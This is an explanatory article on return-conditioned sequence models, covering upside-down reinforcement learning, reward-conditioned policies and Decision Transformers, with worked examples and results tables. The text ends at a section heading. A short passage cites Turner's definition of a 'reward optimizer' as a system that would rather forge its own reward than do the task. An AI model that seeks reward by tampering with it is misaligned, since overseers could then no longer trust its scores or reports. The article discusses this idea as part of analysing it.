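# Return-conditioned behaviour and reward inference in sequence models

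## What it means to condition on, infer or maximise a reward

A sequence model is a computer program that continues sequences. Engineers train it on a large collection of examples, such as web pages, chess games or logs of robot movements, adjusting its internal numbers (weights) until it predicts well what comes next. The language models behind chat assistants are sequence models. This kind of training aims for accurate prediction whether or not the behaviour in the examples is good, so a model trained on a million mediocre chess games should play mediocre chess if it predicts accurately.

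A user can often get a sequence model to produce something better than the average of its training data by putting a description of a good outcome at the start of the sequence. The description can be a sentence or a number, such as a target game score. Behaviour that varies with such a number is called return-conditioned behaviour. A stronger claim is that sequence models work out for themselves what counts as success, and a still stronger claim is that they pursue it. Judging these claims requires some terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems with numerical rewards.

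### States, actions and rewards

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces the vocabulary with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, and the action is to switch the heater on or off. The reward is a number that scores each time step, here 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, for instance "on below 70°F, off otherwise". A policy can also be probabilistic, in which case it is usually written $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$.

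Suppose the thermostat runs for six steps and the room measures 65, 67, 69, 71, 73 and 71 degrees. The rewards are 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 and 1. One such run from start to finish is an episode, and its return is the sum of its rewards, here 3. The return-to-go at a given step is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end, so it is 3 at the start, 2 at the fourth step and 1 at the sixth. With $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$ and $T$ for the last step, the return-to-go is

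$$\hat{R}_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}.$$

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the thermostat starts by switching the heater on and off roughly at random. Over many episodes, training makes rewarding actions more likely, and the policy gradually becomes sensible. The aim is to maximise the expected return, which is the return averaged over all the chance events in the room and in the policy itself.

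*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines offline reinforcement learning as the search for a reward-maximising policy using a fixed set of recorded episodes, with no new interaction. This is useful when trial and error is too slow or too dangerous. The behaviour policy is whatever produced the recordings, such as an older controller, a human operator or a crowd of players. The difficulty is that the recordings have gaps. If they contain no case of the heater running at 72°F, the learner has no record of what would have happened and cannot find out.

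### Imitation and next-token prediction

In supervised learning, each training input comes with a right answer, and training reduces a loss, a number that measures how far the model's prediction is from that answer. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaeger and Geiger, 2023) explains that a model can be trained on a reward even if nobody knows the best action or has a formula for the reward, as long as somebody can measure it. The paper's example is the running time of a program.

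Behaviour cloning is supervised learning on a log of behaviour. The model learns to imitate the behaviour policy by predicting the action it took in each state. Murphy notes that this assumes an expert produced the log. If a careless operator produced half of it, a model that imitates the log accurately will be careless about half the time.

Next-token prediction is imitation of people who write. A token is a word or a piece of one, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token given the text so far. Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go*, set its objective beside that of reward-based training. For a collection of texts $\mathcal{D}$ and weights $\theta$, text prediction seeks

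$$\max_{\theta} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

the weights under which the tokens that people actually wrote are most probable. Reward-based training seeks

$$\max_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(x)\Big],$$

the weights under which the model's own output earns the most reward on average. Only the latter formula contains a reward. The texts also come from different places: a fixed collection in text prediction, the model itself in reward-based training.

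Even in reward-based training, the model does not normally receive the reward as an input. Sam Ringer makes this point in *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, describing reward as the mechanism that selects a model's parameters. He compares it to breeding only the dogs that sit on command, which produces obedient dogs although no dog ever gets a biscuit. Reward information can therefore shape the weights during training or appear in the input as a number, and the phrase "without explicit rewards" often does not make clear which is meant.

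### What "without explicit rewards" can mean

Some systems have returns in their training data but don't include predictions of those returns in the loss. One is upside-down reinforcement learning, which trains a policy to carry out commands of the form "collect this much reward in this many steps". Another is the Decision Transformer. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, gave a transformer (the network design behind most language models) recorded sequences of returns-to-go, states and actions, and trained it to predict only the actions. They saw no improvement when they also trained it to predict states and returns-to-go. Murphy describes the method as behaviour cloning with the return-to-go as an additional input.

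A Decision Transformer therefore uses a good deal of reward information. Before training, someone must define a reward, record it at every step and add it up for every episode. After training, the user enters a target return, and the program subtracts the reward received after each action so that the input always shows how much remains to be collected. However, the training objective does not push the model towards higher reward.

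Other datasets record no return but contain signs of skill or quality. A strong player's opening moves differ from a beginner's, and a carefully laid-out solution ends in the right answer more often than a scribbled one. A model that predicts well should learn these patterns and, when given a good beginning, continue it to a good ending.

A cue can improve a model's answers even if its meaning is unrelated to quality. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) fixed the first two tokens of answers from Olmo-3-7B, an openly documented language model, to a full stop with two line breaks followed by "Okay". Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 42% to 78%, with no change to the weights and no reward in the prompt. A version trained by reinforcement learning reached 75%. The cue worked because "Okay" opens 83% of the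 machine-written reasoning traces (solutions that spell out their intermediate steps) in the training data. When the researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a late portion of that data and retrained, opening an answer with "Chicken" gave 37.2% accuracy, against 2.4% without the edit. A model can therefore respond to a word because it was associated with good solutions in training, without any estimate of what makes a solution good.

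Finally, the user may state the goal in words, such as "win this game" or "write the fastest program you can". The prompt then contains no return, and the training text may never have paired that sentence with a measured result. Any effect the sentence has on the output must come from text in which people stated a goal and then acted on it, or from later training in following instructions.

### Dependence, inference and maximisation

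Three claims about sequence models are easy to confuse: that the output depends on a stated return, that the model infers an unstated reward, and that it acts to maximise reward. A restaurant kitchen can illustrate the differences.

An apprentice learns to cook from the house notebook. Each page describes one evening's dish and how the cook made it, with the guests' rating at the top. The notebook has a hundred soufflé pages, of which thirty have five stars and seventy, from evenings when the soufflé collapsed, have one. It also has a hundred stew pages, all with four stars. When the owner asks for a five-star evening, the apprentice copies a five-star page, which is always a soufflé. When the owner asks for four stars, he makes stew. His cooking depends on the stated return, which here is the rating. He doesn't need to know what guests enjoy, because he chooses pages by their rating.

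He is not maximising anything either. The soufflé averages $0.3 \times 5 + 0.7 \times 1 = 2.2$ stars and the stew averages 4, so the owner would get better meals on average by asking for fewer stars. The same problem can arise wherever chance affects the outcome, because conditioning on a high return favours actions with a high upper tail rather than a high average, in the terms of *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). Experiments are also needed to establish how far a model's behaviour depends on the requested return. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) cites studies in which models of this type made poor use of the return-to-go and strayed from the user's target.

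If the ratings are torn out of the notebook, the apprentice can still notice which plates came back empty and conclude that the guests like warm, plain food. He has then inferred an unstated reward. The owner next gives him a half-finished page about a cook who has just burnt the onions, and asks him to complete it in the same vein. He writes a convincing account of a bad evening, with cold, fussy food and sulking guests. He could hardly have done this so well without knowing what the guests like, and he has used that knowledge to describe a failure. An accurate text predictor would also use what it had inferred about a reward to describe failure when the text called for it.

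In inverse reinforcement learning, the formal counterpart of the apprentice's conclusion, a program computes a reward function that would explain an expert's recorded behaviour. Imitating the expert takes a further step, computing a good policy for that reward, so here too inferring a reward is separate from maximising it. Murphy stresses that infinitely many reward functions fit any expert. Doubling every reward, for instance, leaves the best behaviour unchanged. A reward function that fits what a model has already done is therefore weak evidence that the model contains it. The function is more interesting if it also predicts what the model does in new situations.

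Maximising a reward does not require a stated target. A cook who tries a different dish every night and repeats whatever raises his average rating will settle on a four-star stew, even if nobody asked for four stars. He may keep making it out of habit after the ratings stop.

Some writers set a stricter standard for saying that a system pursues reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner reserves the term "reward optimizer" for a system that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. A cook of this kind would rather write five stars into the notebook himself than serve an excellent dinner that nobody rates. The stew cook earns good ratings but may never think of forging one. Turner's essay concerns policy-gradient training, in which each update makes the actions that earned reward more probable, but the distinction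 between earning reward and seeking it applies well beyond that setting.

Showing that a model's behaviour depends on a reward, that it infers one or that it maximises one takes different experiments. To show dependence, a researcher changes the reward number in the input, holds the rest fixed and observes the behaviour. To show inference, the researcher must remove the number and rule out the possibility that the model is responding to a surface cue such as "Okay". To show maximisation, the researcher needs cases where the highest-reward action differs from the one in the high-scoring examples. A model that just copies high-scoring examples when given a high number would pass the test for dependence but fail the one for maximisation.

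### Base models and chat models

Many people know language models only as chat assistants, which have had further training after learning to predict text. In *Position*, Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) call a model trained only to predict text "base" and one later trained to follow instructions "instruct". Lambert gives both kinds the same opening, "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, gambling legislation and a plant-breeding treaty, much as a web page might. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model, gives only the name and the dates of his two terms.

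Several stages of training separate the two. In instruction tuning, the model still learns by imitation, from example questions with good answers. Later stages usually use rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences as a score, and training pushes the language model towards high-scoring answers. A newer stage bases rewards on a program's check of the answers, such as solutions to mathematics problems. For InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose recipe became standard, Lambert reports about 10,000 examples for instruction tuning, 33,000 prompts for the scoring model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning, though later recipes have used far more.

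This history limits what we can learn from tests on chat models. Suppose that a chat model writes better code when the prompt promises a high score. Its output depends on the prompt, but we can't tell whether text prediction produced that dependence, because rewards have already shaped the weights. The effect of those rewards can also be hard to spot. Wang and colleagues compared Olmo-3-7B before and after reinforcement learning and found the largest differences in the first two tokens of an answer. The probability of the "Okay" opening rose from 0.14 to 0.65, while the two models' predictions for the text that followed were largely the same.

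Base models avoid this problem, but their output may not be an attempt at the task. Chan and colleagues point out that good textbooks print wrong answers on purpose to explain the mistake, and that a base model given a multiple-choice question may likewise produce a wrong answer as an accurate continuation of the text. Poor performance is then weak evidence of poor ability. They also warn against assuming that findings on base models carry over to instruct models.

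The label "base" is also less precise than it was. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that adding instruction data and reasoning traces to mid-training, the last part of text-prediction training, improved the base model's score on every measure used. Some of those traces may come from models trained with rewards. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) tracks one sign of such data, the word "wait", which often marks a change of course in written-out reasoning. In Olmo 3, it appears at most 0.04 times per thousand tokens through the main part of pretraining and 4.03 times after mid-training. The rates are similar in MiMo-7B-Base (4.95) and SmolLM3-3B-Base (4.18), whose training mixtures also include reasoning data, but only 0.16 in the base version of the older OLMo-2 7B. For studying what text prediction produces by itself, OLMo-2 and Olmo 3 before mid-training are better choices than most base models released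 since.

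## How upside-down reinforcement learning and Decision Transformers work

Small networks that play a game or control a simulated robot are a simpler starting point than language models. They start with random weights, train on no human text, and receive the target return as a plain number, so any response to that number must come from the recorded episodes and the training method.

Most reinforcement learning methods train a network to predict returns. A value function, for example, estimates the return that will follow a given action in a given state, and the program then favours actions with high estimates. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed making the return an input and the action the output. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents Using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, made this a working algorithm.

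### Commands and hindsight labels

In upside-down reinforcement learning, the network receives the current state and a command, and outputs a probability for each action. The command consists of a target return and a horizon, the number of steps in which to collect that return. Supervised training requires examples of a state, a command and an action that helps carry out the command, but none are available at first.

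Hindsight labelling produces such examples from whatever has already happened. Suppose a delivery robot hands over a letter (reward 1), crosses a bridge (reward 0) and hands over a parcel (reward 2).

| Step | State | Action | Reward | Return-to-go | Steps left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first house | hand over letter | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | bridge | cross | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | second house | hand over parcel | 2 | 2 | 1 |

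Even if the robot was acting at random, its first action began a way to collect 3 points in 3 steps, its second began a way to collect 2 points in 2 steps, and its third collected 2 points in 1 step. Each row is therefore a correct training example for the command made up of its last two numbers. An episode in which the robot drops everything in the river is equally usable as an example of how to score 0.

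Schmidhuber's version also uses segments that stop before the end of the episode. The first action then also serves as an example for "1 point in 1 step" and "1 point in 2 steps", and the second for "0 points in 1 step", for six examples in all. An episode of $T$ steps contains $T(T+1)/2$ segments, so 1,000 steps yield about half a million examples. Srivastava and colleagues trained only on segments that run to the end, because they wanted to raise the total reward per episode.

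### The supervised loss

If there were only a few states and actions, the program could find the right response to a command by counting:

$$B(a \mid s, d^r, d^h) = \frac{N^a(s, d^r, d^h)}{N(s, d^r, d^h)}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of recorded segments that start in state $s$, last $d^h$ steps and collect a return of $d^r$, and $N^a$ is the number of those that begin with action $a$. The same target return can require different actions under different horizons, which Srivastava and colleagues illustrate with a toy environment. From the start state, one action gives a reward of 2 but leads to a state where the only move gives a reward of −1, while the other action gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Given the command "1 point in 1 step", the agent should take the second action, and given "1 point in 2 steps", it should take the first.

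In a realistic game, most combinations of state, return and horizon never occur in the records, so a neural network has to generalise from those that do. For discrete actions, its loss on each example is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the recorded action. If the network gives "cross" a probability of 0.5 after the command "2 points in 2 steps", the example adds 0.69 to the loss, and at 0.9 it adds 0.11. Returns enter this loss only as inputs to the network, so imitating the river episode perfectly after a command for 0 points reduces the loss just as much as imitating the delivery perfectly after a command for 3.

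A network can also reduce the loss while ignoring the command, especially early in training, when the episodes are much alike. Srivastava and colleagues got very inconsistent results from ordinary networks that simply took the command as a few extra inputs beside the state. They had more success with designs in which the command multiplies the network's internal features. In one of these, an observation $o$ and a command $c$ combine as

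$$y = f(Vo + q) \cdot \sigma(Uc + p),$$

where $U$, $V$, $p$ and $q$ are learned weights, $f$ is a simple nonlinear function and $\sigma$ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1. The command can thus turn each feature of the observation up or down. So even here, where every training example carries a correct return, the researchers had to design the network to make its behaviour depend on the return reliably.

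### Asking for slightly more than before

Srivastava and colleagues collected data during training instead of starting from a fixed dataset. For LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the program first ran 50 episodes with random actions. It then repeated a cycle of 150 training updates on stored episodes followed by 20 new episodes. It kept only the 600 episodes with the highest returns so far.

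The program based its commands for new episodes on the 100 stored episodes with the highest returns. It set the horizon to their average length and drew the target return at random between $M$ and $M + S$, where $M$ and $S$ are the mean and standard deviation of their returns. If those episodes averaged 150 points with a standard deviation of 20, the targets would lie between 150 and 170. Through generalisation or luck, some new episodes beat the old ones, entered the store and raised $M$ for the next round. Schmidhuber also mentions a bolder rule of asking for twice the highest return so far.

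During an episode, the program updates the command after every step by subtracting the reward from the target return and one from the horizon. Suppose the delivery robot starts with "3 points in 3 steps". It delivers the letter and receives 1 point, so the command becomes "2 points in 2 steps". It crosses the bridge and receives nothing, which leaves "2 points in 1 step". Delivering the parcel then earns the remaining 2 points. If the letter had been lost and earned 0, the next command would have been "3 points in 2 steps". The recorded episode contains no example of that command, so the network would have to generalise from other examples.

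For evaluation, Srivastava and colleagues set the target to $M$, assuming the system can repeat a return it has recently achieved. They acknowledge that this assumption fails when chance has a large influence.

They also state that the method does not formally maximise expected return. Training minimises imitation error at every level of return, and the surrounding program pushes towards high scores by choosing which episodes to keep and which commands to issue. Once this process has found good behaviour, Schmidhuber suggests training another, smaller network on only the successful episodes, without any command input. That network could earn high returns even though its behaviour would not depend on a stated return.

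### The 2019 results

Srivastava and colleagues ran their method 20 times on each of four tasks. They compared it with DQN, A2C, TRPO, PPO and DDPG, which estimate returns, adjust the policy directly to increase returns, or do both. They report the results mostly as learning curves.

| Task | Usual threshold for success | Result of upside-down reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 200 | above 200; similar to DQN, behind A2C |
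| TakeCover (dodging fireballs) | 750 | well ahead of DQN and A2C |
| Swimmer (a three-link robot) | 360 | ahead of TRPO and PPO, level with DDPG |
| InvertedDoublePendulum (balancing a two-link pole on a cart) | 9,100 | slower than the other methods; most runs reached the maximum of about 9,300, some failed |

The researchers chose these already solved problems to make a careful comparison, not to set records. The more distinctive result came when they withheld all reward until the last step of each episode. In the delivery example, the rewards would become 0, 0 and 3 and the returns-to-go 3, 3 and 3, so the first action would keep the same label. Many standard methods pass reward information back through the episode one or a few steps at a time, so long delays hurt them. On the delayed version of LunarLander, only one variant of A2C performed well, and only with very few of its settings.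 Upside-down reinforcement learning kept much of its performance, and it improved on the pendulum.

### Reward-conditioned policies

Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, developed a very similar method at about the same time, but derived it from reward maximisation. They looked for a policy with the highest possible expected return that stays close to the behaviour policy. Let $\tau$ stand for an episode, $Z$ for its return, $p_\mu$ for the distribution of episodes and returns under the behaviour policy, and $p_\pi$ for the distribution under the new policy. The problem is then

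$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{p_\pi}[Z] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\pi(\tau, Z)\,\|\,p_\mu(\tau, Z)\big) \le \varepsilon,$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. The solution multiplies the probability of each episode by $e^{Z/\beta}$ (and rescales), with a larger $\beta$ for a tighter limit $\varepsilon$. Kumar and colleagues split it into two parts:

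$$p^*(\tau \mid Z) = p_\mu(\tau \mid Z), \qquad p^*(Z) \propto p_\mu(Z)\, e^{Z/\beta}.$$

Under the equation on the left, the new policy should reach any given return the same way the behaviour policy did, so it can be trained by plain supervised learning with hindsight labels. All the improvement comes from the equation on the right, under which the program should request high returns more often than they occurred. If half the recorded episodes scored 1 and half scored 3, then with $\beta = 2$ the program should request 3 about 73% of the time. Splitting the problem into these two equations assumes that the policy can deliver whatever return the program requests, which chance can prevent.

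Kumar and colleagues drew targets from a normal distribution that they kept near the top of the values seen so far. In one variant, RCP-R, the program draws a target return once per episode and holds it fixed. Srivastava and colleagues object that holding the target fixed creates a mismatch between training and use. In the delivery episode, the training label at the second house is 2, but a robot with an initial target of 3 would still have 3 as its input there. This gap can become wider in longer episodes.

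The other variant, RCP-A, conditions on an advantage, the return that followed an action minus the return normally expected from that state. A return-to-go of 2 counts as good at a house where the robot usually collects nothing and as poor at one where it usually collects 5. The program has to train a value function to estimate the expected return, so RCP-A loses some of the simplicity that motivated the method.

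RCP-A performed much better than RCP-R overall, beating it on all four benchmark tasks and scoring 238 on LunarLander, though both variants trailed the best reinforcement learning methods of the time. Kumar and colleagues compared the 238 with a score of about 150 for upside-down reinforcement learning, but the later version of that method passed 200, so the real difference was smaller. They also trained both variants on fixed recordings of a mediocre policy. RCP-A did better than the recorded policy, while RCP-R did about as well as behaviour cloning, so conditioning on return alone gave no clear gain over imitation in that test.

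### The Decision Transformer in training and in use

The Decision Transformer, which Chen and colleagues introduced two years later, learns from fixed recordings and takes several past steps as input. In its format the delivery episode becomes nine tokens,

$$(3,\; s_1,\; a_1,\; 2,\; s_2,\; a_2,\; 2,\; s_3,\; a_3),$$

with a return-to-go, a state and an action for every step. A token here is a number, a list of numbers or an image rather than a piece of a word. Learned layers convert each one into a vector of the same length, and the model adds another vector that encodes the step number. A causal mask then restricts the transformer, so that its output at any position can draw only on that position and earlier ones.

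During training, the model predicts the next action at each state token. It has to predict $a_1$ from $(3, s_1)$, $a_2$ from the first five tokens and $a_3$ from the first eight. For discrete actions the loss on the whole episode is

$$-\tfrac{1}{3}\Big[\log \pi(a_1 \mid 3, s_1) + \log \pi(a_2 \mid 3, s_1, a_1, 2, s_2) + \log \pi(a_3 \mid 3, s_1, a_1, 2, s_2, a_2, 2, s_3)\Big].$$

As in upside-down reinforcement learning, the returns serve only as inputs.

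For continuous actions, such as the force on a robot's joint, Chen and colleagues used the squared difference between the predicted and recorded actions as the loss. A model trained this way can average incompatible solutions. Schmidhuber gives the example of a robot that passes an obstacle equally often on the left (action 0) and on the right (action 1), with the same high reward each time. The prediction that minimises squared error is 0.5, which steers the robot straight into the obstacle.

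The model's input contains only the most recent $K$ steps, or $3K$ tokens. With $K = 2$, it would predict the delivery of the parcel without any record of the letter. Chen and colleagues set $K$ to 50 for the Atari game Pong, 30 for three other Atari games, 20 for most of the simulated robots and 5 for Reacher, a short reaching task.

To use the trained model, the user enters a target return of 3 and the first state, and the model outputs an action. The robot carries out the action and receives a reward of 1. The program then appends the action, the new return-to-go $3 - 1 = 2$ and the new state, and the model outputs the next action. After a reward of 0 the return-to-go stays at 2, and after the last reward it reaches 0. If the user enters 5 and the robot behaves the same way, the returns-to-go are 5, 4 and 4. The recorded delivery doesn't contain this sequence, so the model's output depends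 on the other recorded episodes and on how the network extrapolates.

The user must therefore choose a sensible target, and Chen and colleagues used rules of thumb. On most robot tasks they asked for roughly an expert's score, such as 3,600 on Hopper, a one-legged jumper. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, half the expert score worked better, which they attributed to the lower returns in the data. They asked for about the highest return in the data in Breakout and Pong, and about five times that in Qbert and Seaquest.

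They also let the model propose its own target in a small demonstration, where the task was to find the shortest path through a network of 20 points and the training data were 1,000 random walks. Here the researchers did train the model to predict returns. They multiplied its probability for each return by a factor that favoured shorter paths, raised to the tenth power. The paths it generated were close to the shortest possible, and 15.8% of them appeared nowhere in the data, because the model had joined pieces of different walks (stitching). The model estimated which path lengths were achievable, but the preference for short ones came from the researchers' formula.

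### The 2021 results

Chen and colleagues compared the Decision Transformer mainly with conservative Q-learning (CQL), a leading offline method at the time. CQL trains a value function to give deliberately pessimistic estimates. For each Atari game, they used 500,000 steps, 1% of those recorded while another program learned the game. A score of 0 corresponds to random play and 100 to a professional player. The cloning columns show results for a model of the same design without the return input, trained on either all the data or the best-scoring tenth.

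| Game | Decision Transformer | Same, with $K = 1$ | CQL | Cloning, all data | Cloning, best 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 73.9 | 211.1 | 138.9 | 28.5 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 13.6 | 104.2 | 17.3 | 6.6 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 2.5 | 111.9 | 85.2 | 2.5 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.1 |

The comparison with cloning on all data isolates the effect of the return input. Adding this input nearly doubled the score in Breakout, although the three runs there differed widely. It added about 20 points in Pong and made no clear difference in the other games.

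Past steps mattered more. With $K = 1$, where the model sees only the current step, the score in Pong fell from 106.1 to 2.5. Chen and colleagues suggest that earlier moves help the model identify which policy produced an episode, and so predict the next move. That would be an inference about the policy, separate from any response to the stated return. The experiment is compatible with this explanation but does not test it against others.

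The robot tasks came mostly from D4RL, a public collection of recorded episodes in which scores are scaled so that an expert policy gets 100. Over nine datasets, the Decision Transformer averaged 74.7, CQL 63.9 and behaviour cloning 46.4. However, cloning did much better when it used only good episodes. On the eight datasets for which the researchers report this comparison, cloning the best tenth averaged 56.7 and the Decision Transformer 56.1. Setting a high target return seems to have worked there much like selecting good demonstrations, but it spared the researchers the trial runs needed to decide how much data to keep. In Atari, where data were scarce, cloning only the best episodes discarded too much data.

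Results were similar in Key-to-Door, a small grid world. The agent passes through a room with a key, an empty room and a room with a door, and earns a reward at the door only if it picked up the key. After training on 10,000 episodes of random actions, the Decision Transformer succeeded in 94.6% of attempts, and behaviour cloning on only the successful episodes succeeded in 95.1%. The success rate was 13.3% for CQL and 1.6% for behaviour cloning on all episodes. Delaying rewards also had little effect on the Decision Transformer in Hopper. When the researchers moved all reward to the last step in one Hopper dataset, its score went from 107.6 to 107.3, while CQL's fell from 111.0 to 9.0.

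In another Key-to-Door experiment, Chen and colleagues trained the model to predict returns as well as actions. Its predicted chance of success changed during an episode after events such as picking up the key. This suggests that a sequence model can learn to estimate future reward, although this one was given the correct returns throughout training.

### Horizon, memory and new data

Chen and colleagues name context length and network design as the main practical differences between their method and upside-down reinforcement learning. The Decision Transformer also lacks a horizon input, so a user can't ask it for 3 points in 10 steps rather than in 100. It does receive the step number, from which it can work out the remaining time if every episode has the same length. Schmidhuber had already allowed for dropping the horizon when only the total reward per episode matters.

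Upside-down reinforcement learning can also use memory. Srivastava and colleagues gave their networks only the current state (in TakeCover, the last eight video frames), but Schmidhuber described a version with a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier steps. That version rewrites past commands to match what happened, so the history always looks as if the network had obeyed. A Decision Transformer leaves its earlier returns-to-go unchanged. If the user asks for a return of 5 and the robot throws the letter in the river, the input pairs a return-to-go of 5 with a disastrous action, a combination that hindsight labels would rarely produce.

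The biggest difference between the two methods is that upside-down reinforcement learning collects its own episodes, while the original Decision Transformer learns only from recorded ones. *Online Decision Transformer* (Zheng, Zhang and Grover, 2022) combines the two approaches by training on recordings first, then letting the model act and learn from the results. They report that the original design collapses if it is simply used to gather new data, partly because it always outputs the same action in the same situation and so never explores.

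Their model outputs a mean and a variance for each action and draws the action at random from that distribution. Training still imitates recorded actions, but with a lower limit on randomness:

$$\min_\theta J(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad H_\theta \ge \beta.$$

Here $J$ is the average negative log-probability of the recorded actions, $H_\theta$ is the entropy (a measure of how spread out the action probabilities are) averaged over $K$ steps, and $\beta$ is now the chosen minimum. The store of episodes starts with the highest-scoring recordings, and each new episode replaces the oldest. If the target return is 5 and the robot collects rewards of 1, 0 and 2, the program stores the episode with returns-to-go of 3, 2 and 2, instead of the 5, 4 and 4 based on the target. Zheng and colleagues report that their method is competitive with the best methods on D4RL and gains more from the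 online phase than those methods do.

The gains depend on good recorded data. Yan, Schwing and Wang (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers*, found that the method struggles after training on low-reward data, which they trace to target returns far above what the model can currently achieve. Adding updates from TD3, a standard method that uses a value function to improve actions, helped considerably. *Online Finetuning Decision Transformers with Pure RL Gradients* (2026) explains that improvement depends on how the return changes when the action changes. A return-conditioned policy learns the reverse relation, from returns to actions, so knowing which actions accompanied scores of 1 and 3 may give little guidance on how to reach 10.

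*A Survey on Transformers in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found no Decision Transformer trained from scratch on new episodes, without recordings. The survey suggests that the constantly changing data could badly damage the policy. Upside-down reinforcement learning, which used smaller networks, had started from random actions instead of recordings.

| | Upside-down reinforcement learning | Reward-conditioned policies | Decision Transformer | Online Decision Transformer |
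|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | own episodes | own episodes; also tested on recordings | recordings | recordings, then own episodes |
| Command | return and steps remaining | fixed return, or an advantage redrawn at each step | return remaining | return remaining |
| Past steps in the input | none in most tests | none | last $K$ | last $K$ |

### Commands other than a single number

Hindsight labelling works with any description that a recorded episode satisfies. Schmidhuber proposes commands of the form "more than this much reward". The program switches on an extra input that signals "more than" and labels an episode with half, three quarters or seven eighths of its actual return. The delivery, which scored 3, then serves as an example of how to collect more than 1.5, 2.25 and 2.625 points. To explore, the program can set its command to "more than the highest return so far", which at least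 has the same form as the commands in the training examples.

When outcomes depend partly on chance, Schmidhuber suggests labelling actions with estimated average rewards instead of the rewards that actually followed. In the restaurant notebook, every soufflé page would then be labelled 2.2 stars, and a request for a high rating would lead to the stew. Estimating those averages brings back part of the reward prediction that the method was designed to avoid.

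A command can also name a state to reach. If the robot ended up at the second house, the episode is an example of how to get there, whatever the reward. Schmidhuber combines the two kinds of request, as in collecting a certain reward within a certain time and finishing in a particular place. Another example is visiting a place at least three times but no more than five. In principle, any test a computer can run on a recorded episode could become a command, though a network can be trained on only a limited number of them.

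His most unusual proposal uses video. A robot moves, perhaps at random, and a person imitates it on camera. The robot then learns to reproduce its original movements from the video. After it has trained on enough pairs of videos and movements, the person films a new task and the robot attempts it. The person could also describe the robot's behaviour in speech or text, train it to reproduce the behaviour from the description, and then describe something it has never done.

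## Theory: when asking for a high return produces one

A return-conditioned network can miss its target because it had too little data or fit the data poorly. Most of the theory at first excludes these problems by assuming unlimited data and a network that predicts it perfectly. Even such a network can produce returns far below those its user requests.

### The conditioning formula

Suppose that in some state the behaviour policy turned left in 80 of 100 recorded episodes and right in 20. A return-to-go of 7 followed 8 of the left turns and 12 of the right turns. A model that predicts accurately and is asked for a return-to-go of 7 will therefore turn right 60% of the time (12 of 20).

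The general formula follows from the definition of conditional probability. Let $\beta(a \mid s)$ be the behaviour policy and $g$ the return-to-go. The probability that action $a$ and return $g$ occur together in state $s$ is $\beta(a \mid s)\,P(g \mid s, a)$. Dividing by the overall probability of $g$ in that state gives

$$P(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)}.$$

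For the right turn, this is $0.2 \times 0.6 / 0.2 = 0.6$. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the result as an importance-weighted behaviour policy. The fraction raises the probability of actions that were followed by $g$ more often than usual and lowers the probability of the others.

We can use the formula to infer which action probably accompanied a return of $g$. Similarly, if a friend wins the lottery, we can be certain that the friend bought a ticket, but that is no reason to buy one. To decide whether a ticket is worth buying, we need to know what happens to everyone who buys one, and the formula includes only the outcome $g$.

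The formula also depends on the behaviour policy. If the behaviour policy never took an action, the formula gives that action a probability of 0, however good it is. And $P(g \mid s, a)$ describes what happened when the behaviour policy also chose all the later actions, so a strong first move gets little weight if the behaviour policy usually lost the advantage afterwards.

### A safe option and a risky one

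In a simple example, an agent makes a single choice between a safe option that always gives a return of 5 and a risky option that gives 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 1. The recordings contain 100 episodes of each.

| Target return | Recorded episodes with that return | Model's choice | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10, all risky | risky | 1 |
| 5 | 100, all safe | safe | 5 |
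| 0 | 90, all risky | risky | 1 |

A request for 10 produces the same behaviour as a request for 0. Requesting 10 also does worse than plain imitation, which would choose each option half the time and average 3. More data would not help. Even if the behaviour policy had taken the risky option in only 1% of episodes, every episode with a return of 10 would still come from the risky option, so the model would choose it every time. A reinforcement learner with a KL penalty for departing from the behaviour policy would favour the safe option because it compares average returns.

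*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives a more extreme version, in which one action always earns 10 and the other leads to 100 with probability 0.01. The paper calls a policy inconsistent if its average return differs from the return it was conditioned on. In both examples the model predicts the data perfectly and its output depends strongly on the stated return, but it does not maximise anything.

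### A guarantee for nearly deterministic environments

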